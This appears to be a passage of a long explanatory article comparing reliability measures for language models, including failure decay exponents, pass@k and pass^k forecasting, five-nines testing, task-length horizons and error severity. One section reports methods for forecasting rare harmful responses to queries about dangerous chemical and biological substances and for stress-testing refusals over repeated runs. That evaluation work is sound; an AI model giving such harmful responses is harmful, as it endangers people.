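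The conclusion about understanding also depends on each question having a single answer that a competent system could work out. That is reasonable for a sum but not for the next word of an article. A person who fully understood the sentence about the keys would still often guess the wrong piece of furniture. Zhan and colleagues' power laws fit most closely on the writing tests, where no human reader could meet a standard of zero failures.

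None of this shows that models do understand. Researchers could test the idea that models search outwards from a remembered answer by taking questions a model answers correctly, changing one detail in each, and measuring how far the new correct answer is from the old one. If the sandpile account is right, failure counts should grow with that distance, even among questions that are equally hard when asked on their own. Zhan and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

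### The exponent depends on the test set

In the mixture account, α depends on how a model's success probabilities are spread over the test items, so changing the items can change α even if the model stays the same.

The next table shows that a small change to the test is enough to alter the result. It takes the test with evenly spread success probabilities and either removes the hardest 1 per cent of items or adds the same number of equally hard ones.

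| Test set | Accuracy | Slope from 10 to 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50.0% | 1.89 |
| Hardest 1% of items removed | 50.5% | 2.03 |
| Hardest 1% of items doubled | 49.5% | 1.79 |

Removing 1 per cent of the items moves the same model from Limited to Capable, while its accuracy changes by half a percentage point. Test designers routinely make changes of this size, for example when they suspect that questions no model has solved contain mistakes and drop them. Some of these questions are faulty and others are just hard, and dropping both makes the tail thinner.

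Longer problems have a similar effect. In the earlier example with 95 per cent accuracy per step, solutions averaging 20 steps gave an α of about 1.97. If they average 40 steps, α drops to about 1.49, although accuracy per step is unchanged.

The same applies to rank counts, because a legal code and web pages differ in how predictable their words are. A lower α on one kind of text may mean that the model has learned less about it, or that the writers had more words to choose from. Comparing two models on identical items avoids this problem, as long as neither model's slope depends on a few items in the tail.

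## Forecasts built on fitted exponents

Researchers use fitted exponents to forecast results for larger models or more attempts. The forecasts for larger models extend about fifteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest model tested. The forecasts for more attempts extend at most three orders of magnitude, so researchers can often check them.

### How large a model would need to be

Zhan and colleagues measured α for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they plotted α against model size on logarithmic axes, the points for each task lay near a rising straight line. They extended each line to α = 3, the threshold for their Autonomous level, to estimate the model size needed to reach it.

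| Task | Parameters needed | Time until such a model is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | about 10^18 | about 30 years |
| Question answering, patents, medical and academic papers | about 10^21 | about 40 years |
| General web text | about 10^26 | about 70 years |

The dates are calculated from a starting point of one trillion parameters for the largest trainable model. They are based on the assumptions that chip performance doubles every 18 months and that each doubling lets developers double model size at little extra cost. Going from 10^12 to 10^26 parameters takes about 46.5 doublings, or 70 years. With the hardware of February 2025, the chips needed just to load the largest model would have cost 40 million times Apple's market value.

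The assumption about cost is optimistic. A larger model normally needs more training text too, which Zhan and colleagues mention but don't account for in their dates. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the computation grows with the square of the model's size, so the size doubles only every 36 months and the 70 years become 140. Higher spending would shorten the wait.

Fitting a straight line is also a choice. The points stay closest to the line in coding and factual question answering. On the other tasks they bend downwards at the largest sizes, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that if the bend continues, a straight line would "seriously overestimate" larger models. They keep the line because they think the bend may come from training. Methods and data that are enough for a small model may not be enough for one with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and better training could bring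 large models back to the line. This is plausible, but their measurements can't show whether the bend would remain after better training.

### How small errors change the answer

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1.7 at 72 billion parameters and that the line reaches 3 at 10^26 parameters. Then α is proportional to model size raised to the power 0.0163, so a tenfold increase in size raises α by only 3.8 per cent. Over the measured range, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α would rise from 1.57 to 1.70.

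If α for the smallest model were 1.54 or 1.59 instead of 1.57, the slope would change by about 20 per cent. The next table shows how this and two other small changes affect the forecast under the original assumption about chips.

| Assumption | Size at which α reaches 3 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The line as described | 10^26 | 70 |
| Slope 20% steeper | 10^23.5 | 57 |
| Slope 20% shallower | 10^29.8 | 89 |
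| α 10% higher at every size | 10^23.5 | 57 |
| α rises by a fixed amount, not a fixed percentage, with each tenfold increase in size | 10^32 | 100 |

The last row uses a different formula that matches the original at both ends of the measured range. Between those ends, the two formulas differ by at most 0.002 in α, which is too little to notice in practice, but their forecasts differ by a factor of a million.

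For general text there may be no such size, since human wording may be too varied for even a perfect predictor to reach 3.

### Training methods, reasoning and tools

The line relates α to size and leaves out everything else that developers can change. Zhan and colleagues compared models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and found that newer ones tended to do better. They see this as a reason to be optimistic about the line, but it also shows that size is not the only way to raise α. In the example above, a training method that raised α by 10 per cent at every size would have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by about 350.

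The word-rank test also gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, run its code or use a calculator.

Results on whole tasks look very different. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval and checked each program with automatic tests. Two of the models each solved almost all the problems within a few attempts: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. The projected parameter count for coding is about 50 million times that of gpt-oss-20b.

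The two results are compatible, because writing a program that works is a different task from predicting a programmer's next word. HumanEval's problems are also short and old, and models may have seen them in training. Still, the 30-year forecast is of little use to someone who just wants working programs.

Measuring α on newer models of similar size would show how much training alone has changed the exponent. The test takes little compute, and Zhan and colleagues have published their code.

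### Extending a pass@k curve

Suppose a tester can afford 50 attempts per item and wants to know how many items the model would solve with 1,000. Up to 50, the tester can calculate pass@k directly. For an item with s successes in n attempts, the estimate is

1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record are all failures. The formula has no meaning when k is larger than n, so the usual next step is to fit a straight line to the known part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extend it.

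*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting the pass@k curve by ordinary regression works badly with few attempts. Ordinary regression ignores the dependence between points on the curve, which all come from the same success counts. For an item with at least one success and one failure, any one value of pass@k determines all the others. Ordinary regression also ignores large differences in the points' precision. With 100 attempts at an item whose success probability is 0.01, the standard error is 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 100.

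Some test sets do not follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k. Suppose the unsolved share is exactly

0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2

The true coverage exponent is 0.2, because the second term is larger when k is large. But a line through the points at 1 and 10 attempts has a slope of 0.92. Extended to 10,000 attempts, the line predicts that 0.011 per cent of items remain unsolved. The real share is 0.32 per cent, about 30 times as high.

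In the tests by Kazdan and colleagues, regression did badly, often predicting pass rates above 100 per cent. Their formula may be partly responsible. As written, it fits a power law to pass@k itself, so its predictions have no upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the power law to the negative logarithm of pass@k, which keeps predictions from exceeding 100 per cent.

### Fitting the success probabilities instead

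Schaeffer and colleagues estimate b from the way success probabilities vary across items, since the density near zero determines the exponent. Their method has four steps:

1. Make n attempts at every item and count the successes.
2. Divide the range of success probabilities into bins, with everything below 1/n in the lowest bin, and count the items in each.
3. Choose a family of curves, such as Beta distributions with an adjustable upper limit, and find the curve most likely to produce those bin counts.
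4. Read b from the shape of the curve near zero, or use the whole curve to calculate pass@k for any k.

The upper limit is adjustable because, on most of the test sets, even the easiest item has a success probability of only about 0.01 or 0.1.

To compare this method with regression, they created artificial data with a known b and gave both methods small subsets of it. The relative error, |b̂ − b|/b, was about a tenth as large with the new method, and regression needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well. The true exponent is unknown for real data, so they could show only that the two methods roughly agree when both use all available attempts. The agreement was closer for mathematics problems than for harmful requests.

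A tester can also use the method to predict, without extending any curve, that no power law will appear, as with Llama 3 8B in the tests with harmful requests.

Kazdan and colleagues found that this method is biased. They drew 10,000 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts at each item. The fitted curve put too much weight near zero, which makes items look harder than they are. On real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. (Kazdan and Schaeffer are authors of both papers, so they are partly correcting themselves.)

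Their alternative does without bins. It uses Levi's Beta distribution of success probabilities, with the same parameters a and b. The probability of s successes in n attempts is then

C(n, s) × B(s + b, n − s + a)/B(b, a)

where B is the beta function. A computer finds the a and b that make the observed success counts most probable. Items with no successes need no special treatment, because the formula covers s = 0 like any other count. The forecast is

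pass@k = 1 − B(b, a + k)/B(b, a)

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 coding problems, mathematics problems or harmful requests. They fitted each method to a small part of a record and forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. The new method was the most accurate for nearly every budget and value of k, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. Schaeffer and colleagues had considered the adjustable upper limit critical for a good fit, but Kazdan and colleagues left it out because it did not improve the forecasts.

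### Choosing which items to retry

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the tester divides attempts among the items. Each attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to the one of those with the fewest attempts. Once the model has solved an item, the tester does not return to that item until the model has solved all the others.

This works because easy items provide little information about pass@k at large k. The optimal allocation derived for a simpler estimator gives the most attempts to items with a success probability of 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000.

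One simulation used only 256 attempts in total to forecast pass@1,000 for 64 items with evenly spread success probabilities. The table converts the forecasts' mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per item | More attempts for hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with bins | 17 | 5 |
| Fit without bins | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the bins. However, the simulation favours the new fit because an even spread is a Beta distribution. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty measuring the benefit of the new allocation separately.

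The Beta fit handles impossible items poorly. In another simulation, half the items had a success probability of 0.3 and half had zero, so pass@k could never exceed 50 per cent. A Beta distribution has no group of items at exactly zero, and the forecast was too high when every item got the same number of attempts. Giving the hard items more attempts quickly reduced the error.

Meir and colleagues use a similar allocation to solve as many items as possible on a fixed budget. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, gives each item one attempt per round and drops it once the model solves it. The alternative is to keep trying each item until the model solves it before moving on. If b is below 1, the number of items solved that way grows only as total attempts raised to the power b. With b = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many items.

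The rounds also provide an estimate of b. If success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, then after n rounds the model solves, on average, a share b/(a + b + n) of the remaining items in the next round. Writing R_n for the number of items still unsolved after n rounds, this gives

R_n/(R_n − R_(n+1)) = n/b + (a + b)/b

The left side is the number of unsolved items divided by the number the model solves in the next round. Plotted against n, it is a straight line with slope 1/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a fit up to the 15th round gave b = 0.34 ± 0.01, the same as the value from the pass@k curve. (The paper calls this exponent α. In the notation used here, α is 1.34.)

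That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates come from the same data. Meir and colleagues averaged over many reshufflings of one record of 100 attempts per problem, and a single run would be much noisier. With b = 0.34, the model would solve fewer than four problems in round 16 even if all 164 were still unsolved, and the ratio is infinite for any round in which it solves none. Meir and colleagues give no estimate for the two larger models, which left too few problems unsolved after the first rounds.

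### Rare behaviour among many queries

A developer may also want to forecast harmful responses that no test has yet produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of a few hundred queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of many thousands will be. Here p is the probability that one sampled response to a query shows the harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a toxic gas. This forecast depends on the queries with the highest p, unlike the coverage exponent, which depends on the items with the lowest.

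They give each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If its slope is −c, the highest probability to expect among n queries, p_n, follows a power law:

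−ln p_n ∝ n^(−1/c)

Suppose c is 5 and the worst of 1,000 queries produces a harmful response 0.1 per cent of the time. The forecast is then 1.3 per cent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 6.4 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for at least 10,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. The alternative method was a log-normal model fitted to all the test queries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

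| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low make a language model look safer than it is, and the extreme-value method produced them in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal model.

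The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error in forecasting the highest p was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Each forecast is based on ten queries, so it can change considerably with the choice of test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers who adapt to the model's answers may send different ones.

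### Which forecasts researchers can check

Researchers can check a forecast about attempts or queries by making the extra attempts and counting the results. Making 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems takes 1.28 million answers, which is expensive but possible. Once someone has published such a record, others can test new methods by hiding most of it, as Kazdan and colleagues did. They point out that AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger than 10,000.

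Forecasts about larger models can also be tested if the extrapolation is short. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple. They fitted a power law relating the negative logarithm of accuracy to the amount of computation used in training, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error on twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

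They also fitted a formula for pass@k on HumanEval:

ln(−ln pass@k) = c₀ + c₁ ln C + c₂ ln k + c₃ ln C ln k

where C is the training computation. The last term lets the curve fall more steeply with k as C grows, which means that the coverage exponent rises with training. On results left out of the fit, the average error was 2.8 percentage points.

Nobody can check the forecast for 10^26 parameters in this way without building the model. Even a model with a trillion parameters would cover only about one of the fifteen orders of magnitude in the extrapolation. But researchers can fit the line to the smaller Qwen2.5 models and see whether it predicts α for the larger ones. On the tasks where the points bend downwards, the line would overestimate α at 32 and 72 billion parameters, so it already fails over a roughly tenfold increase in size.

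## How the exponent compares with other reliability measures

The failure decay rate α applies to repeated attempts, but many users care more about whether the next answer will be right, whether an agent will do the same job correctly every day, how long a job it can finish, or how much damage a mistake would do. Each of these has its own measure, and a model with an excellent α can do badly on any of them.

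### Failure on the next task

Software engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply this definition to language models in a framework called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come at random from an operational profile. An operational profile is the mix of tasks a system meets in actual use, with their frequencies. If θ is the average success probability over that mix, then

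R(n) = θ^n

The formula assumes that each task starts in a new chat, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

The framework's main lesson is that a model's reliability can vary greatly between users. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, a set of school reading-comprehension questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 per cent on BoolQ and 84.0 per cent on RACE-H. The next table shows the formula's results for two invented users, based on these scores.

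| Task mix | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, next ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The first user would hardly notice a difference between the two models on a single task, but the second would see GPT-4o fail nearly three times as often. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H may be a mistake, though. It is far below the 82 per cent of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, yet the paper's description of its graphs puts GPT-4o ahead on that test. The task mix matters either way, but this example is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

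The table treats the measured scores as exact, while HIP-LLM calculates a range. The assessor starts with a range of prior beliefs about the model, updates each with the test results, and reports the highest and lowest estimates. The estimate for one type of task also uses results from related types, such as another kind of programming, which helps when one type has few test items.

Xingyu Zhao, who also co-wrote the HIP-LLM paper, argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that developers should make reliability claims for particular users, not for a model in general. He distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Fault-finding tests deliberately include difficult and unusual cases, so their failure rates may be far from what users experience.

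His example comes from a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The same objection applies to α, because a few nearly impossible questions can determine its value even if users almost never ask them. A tester could weight each item by how often users ask it, but would then need to know those frequencies and have enough commonly asked items in the tail to fit a slope.

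An operational claim must also allow for chance. In Zhao's example, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing conversations end in a serious failure. A test gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent, with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. The company should not accept the system on this evidence, although the estimate is below the limit. Around 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would produce these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need a little more than twice as many conversations to bring the bound below 2.5 per cent.

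The numbers are invented, and Zhao presents his proposals as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole. Obtaining the operational profile is probably the hardest part, because usage records are private and incomplete, and small changes in how people write a request can greatly affect the results. He cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

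### Failures too rare to count directly

A test in which a model never fails still says something about its failure rate. If the model fails with probability p on each independent task, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So if a tester sees no failures in 300 tasks, failure rates above 1 per cent are implausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim of "five nines", or 99.999 per cent success, the tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A fit of α can't use such a result at all, since there are no failure counts above zero.

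The future record is less certain than the bound may suggest. In the simplest Bayesian model that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe, if every success probability is equally likely beforehand, a model that has completed N tasks without a failure will complete n more with probability

(N + 1)/(N + n + 1)

After 1,000 successes in a row, the chance that the next 1,000 tasks all succeed is only about one half. Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent and drawn from the right mix.

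Testing hundreds of thousands of tasks is expensive, and measuring a very low failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of one-tenth that rate, takes about 10 million answers. They reduce this number by searching for the inputs on which a model fails.

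The study turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates in which a computer can change the names and numbers. Each template produced about 100,000 versions of a problem. The study tested three small models and counted a failure when the most common of a model's several answers to the same problem was wrong.

The failures were concentrated on particular values. One template is a question about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to a low level of reasoning, about 82 per cent of failures on this template occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35. In one example, it repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

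The researchers exploit this concentration with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems from the template, with every value equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Change the sampling probabilities so that values which appear often in failures come up more often.
3. Repeat both steps, ten times in the main experiments.
4. Estimate the failure rate from problems drawn with the final probabilities, multiplying each failure by P/Q, where P is the problem's original probability and Q its new one.

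The last step corrects for deliberately choosing hard problems. Suppose a template has 100 equally common values and the model fails on only one of them, 1 per cent of the time. The true failure rate is 0.01 per cent, so 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average. If the tester uses the difficult value in half the samples, they contain about 50 failures. The tester then gives each failure a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the 50 failures count as one. The estimate is still 0.01 per cent, but it is much more precise because it comes from 50 failures. The tester also keeps drawing some problems from the original distribution, in case the model fails on values that the search missed.

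For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to reach the same precision. The next-best combination of model and template needed about 17 times fewer, and on one template with many failures the method needed almost as many samples as ordinary testing.

With these estimates, Kim and colleagues could distinguish between models that look the same on an ordinary test. On problems from a template about fish, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614 per cent. Both models are more than 99.9 per cent accurate, but over a million problems the first would fail about 254 times and the second about 614 times. These rates are for the majority vote of 16 answers, so they don't apply to a user who asks only once.

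This work is also connected to α through the majority vote, which removes occasional slips and leaves mainly the problems that the model repeatedly gets wrong, where another attempt is unlikely to help. The failure rate after voting measures how common these problems are, but not how many attempts each would take to solve.

The method needs templates with known parts, but nobody has a list of adjustable values for the questions people bring to a chatbot or a legal research tool. Uniform sampling from a template also differs from an operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in actual use, though a tester who knew the profile could use it in place of P.

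### Succeeding every time

Some jobs have to go right every time. A company that uses an agent to process refunds gets little comfort from knowing that it would succeed on the second attempt, because the first attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person. The usual measure for such jobs is pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at an item succeed, averaged over items. If an item has success probability p and the attempts are independent, all k succeed with probability p^k. A tester who makes n attempts at an item and sees s successes can estimate this by

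C(s, k)/C(n, k)

which is the fraction from the pass@k estimate with successes in place of failures.

For large k, pass^k depends on the items whose success probability p is very close to 1. The failure decay rate and the share of items still unsolved after k attempts (1 − pass@k) depend instead on the items with p close to 0.

Two invented models, C and D, show how much the measures can differ. Both succeed on 90 per cent of first attempts. Model C's success probabilities follow a Beta(9, 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^8. Model D's follow Beta(0.9, 0.1), whose density is proportional to p^(−0.1) (1 − p)^(−0.9).

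| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Items with p above 0.99 | 8.6% | 62% |
| Items with p below 0.1 | about 1 in a billion | 1.4% |
| Ten failures in a row | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| Ten successes in a row (pass^10) | 47% | 74% |
| Failure decay rate, α | 10 | 1.9 |

Model C makes occasional mistakes on almost every item but hardly ever fails one consistently. Model D is nearly perfect on most items but gets a few wrong almost every time. C therefore has a much better α than D but a much worse pass^10. Under the levels that Zhan and colleagues propose, C is Autonomous and D is Limited, even though C would make at least one mistake in ten repetitions on more than half of all items.

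The result for ten successes in a row is easy to check for model C. The average of p^10 under its distribution is

∫ p^10 × 9p^8 dp = 9/19

or 47 per cent. The corresponding integral for ten failures, with (1 − p)^10 in place of p^10, gives one in 92,378. This also means that a tester could not measure C's exponent in practice. Fitting α to failure counts between 10 and 100 would require millions of items to find even a few dozen counts in that window.

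pass^k has its own power law. If the density of success probabilities near 1 is proportional to (1 − p)^(a−1), then pass^k falls as k^(−a) for large k, by the same argument that links the density near 0 to the coverage exponent. Here a is 1 for model C and 0.1 for model D. With 100 repetitions, pass^k is down to about 8 per cent for C but is still 59 per cent for D. Knowing α puts no limit on a, so a tester can't calculate one from the other.

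The chance of completing ten different tasks drawn at random is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, for both models. HIP-LLM measures this kind of probability, which depends only on the average success probability. pass^k measures the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at the same task. It is higher because a task that a model completes once is probably one of the easier ones for that model, which is then more likely to complete it again.

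Real agents show the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of first attempts at retail tasks but completed only 25 per cent of the tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8). If every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2 per cent. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks quite consistently and others much less so.

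Repeated runs matter for refusals of harmful requests too, because a model that refuses once may comply later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a short test with a longer one on about 90 safety prompts. The short test took three answers to each prompt at a temperature of zero, where answers hardly vary. The longer test took many more, some at higher temperatures. Models that scored similarly on the short test could have substantially different failure rates on the longer one.

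The size of the test explains much of this. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, three independent answers have only about a 3 per cent chance of including a harmful one. Broadwater treats the answers as independent but calls this an approximation, because faults in the service running the model could affect several answers at once.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of the task. Its researchers time skilled people on each task and fit a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds on four tasks in five. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon measures how long a human expert would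 need, not how long an agent can work unattended.

In METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. The researchers had too few tasks to measure 95 per cent horizons with confidence, although many businesses would want at least that level of reliability.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to fill the gap. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length T, like a radioactive substance:

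success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T, the half-life, is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord explains this by supposing that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one step means failing the whole task.

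For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the model gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

The predicted 80 per cent horizon, about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, is roughly right for at least one model. METR originally estimated the 50 and 80 per cent horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its first study, at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's values from March 2026 as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of slightly more than a third. The predictions at 99 per cent and above extend far beyond these measurements and could easily be wrong.

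Ord noted in 2025 that humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they correct earlier mistakes. In 2026 he changed his mind about AI agents and concluded that their failure rate also declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve alone can't support this conclusion, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard items can produce a power law in failure counts.

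Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of four hours and the rest have one of 15 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 45 per cent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on 20 per cent of two-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds on 36 per cent, because almost all of its successes come from the tasks with the four-hour half-life. The failure rate therefore seems to decline with task length, even though it is constant within every task.

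Running each task twice can separate the two explanations if the runs are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example, both runs succeed on 36 per cent of one-hour tasks, the same as the success rate for two-hour tasks. If the failure rate declined during a task, the success rate for one run would fall to that level only on tasks more than twice as long.

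In METR's data, requiring more successful runs shortens the 50 per cent horizon by less than a constant failure rate would predict. Zhao cites an analysis which found that requiring four successful runs instead of one shortens it by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, rather than the predicted 4. For two runs the predicted factor is 2, and his own estimates for the five frontier models in METR's first data release are also lower than that. This could mean that agents fail more often as they get further into a task. It could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, so that an agent can either do a task or not, whatever its length. In METR's later release, however, the result depends on how the researchers obtained the human times.

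Khanal and colleagues plot pass^k against task length for each of ten open models and call the result a reliability decay curve. They gave the models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, ranging from less than five minutes of human work to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two sets of supporting software, which produced 23,392 completed episodes.

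"Decay" means something different in a reliability decay curve than it does in α. The curve shows success falling as tasks get longer, so a steep fall is bad, whereas a high failure decay rate is good.

The results varied greatly by type of work. On software engineering, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some models also moved several ranks between medium and very long tasks, so results on shorter tasks would be a poor guide for choosing a model for long ones. With only three runs per set-up, the estimate of pass^3 for any single task is either 0 or 1, so averages over many tasks are much more informative. Three runs are also far too few to estimate α, because every failure count above 2 is censored.

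### Severity

The measures above usually count failures without weighing them. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) instead scores each answer by how serious its error is, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for confidently invented information, in half-point steps. Wang tested 21 open-weight models on factual questions in eight subjects, with other language models as judges.

He then borrowed a formula from earthquake research. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

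log₁₀ N(m) = A − Bm

where A depends on the total number of errors and B is the severity slope. A larger B means that serious errors are rarer relative to minor ones. (Wang writes this slope as b, but it has nothing to do with the coverage exponent.)

Two models with the same error rate can have very different slopes. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6 per cent of the questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. In the range where the formula applies, each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Someone who uses the answers without checking them has good reason to care about this difference, which neither accuracy nor α can reveal.

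The slope is harder to trust than the idea behind it, because a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models, and a stretched exponential fit 13 of them better. Severity also has only eight possible values above zero, so "heavy-tailed" can mean only that serious errors are more common than an exponential would predict.

The lower cutoff of the fit matters even more here than for failure counts. Larger models appeared to have a greater proportion of severe errors when the cutoff was chosen separately for each model, but the relationship reversed when every model had the same low cutoff. Wang interprets this as a real difference between ordinary and very serious errors, but it also means that any reported slope should come with the range used to fit it.

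The scores are uncertain too, because people who checked a sample of answers that the judges had given a severity of 2 found about a third of the scores too high. The paper reports a total of 10,000 questions, but its breakdown by subject and difficulty adds up to 4,000.

Predicting severe errors from minor ones was no more successful. Wang fitted the slope to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and were usually too low. A company worried about severe errors should count them directly on the questions its users ask, even if that requires a larger test.

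### Choosing a measure

The exponent is most useful when retrying is easy and a program can check whether an attempt is correct, as in an automatic proof search. If models C and D each tried to prove a million theorems with the success probabilities above, C would leave about 11 unproved after ten attempts at each, and D would leave about 13,000. C is therefore the better choice for proof search, although D would be better for processing refunds.

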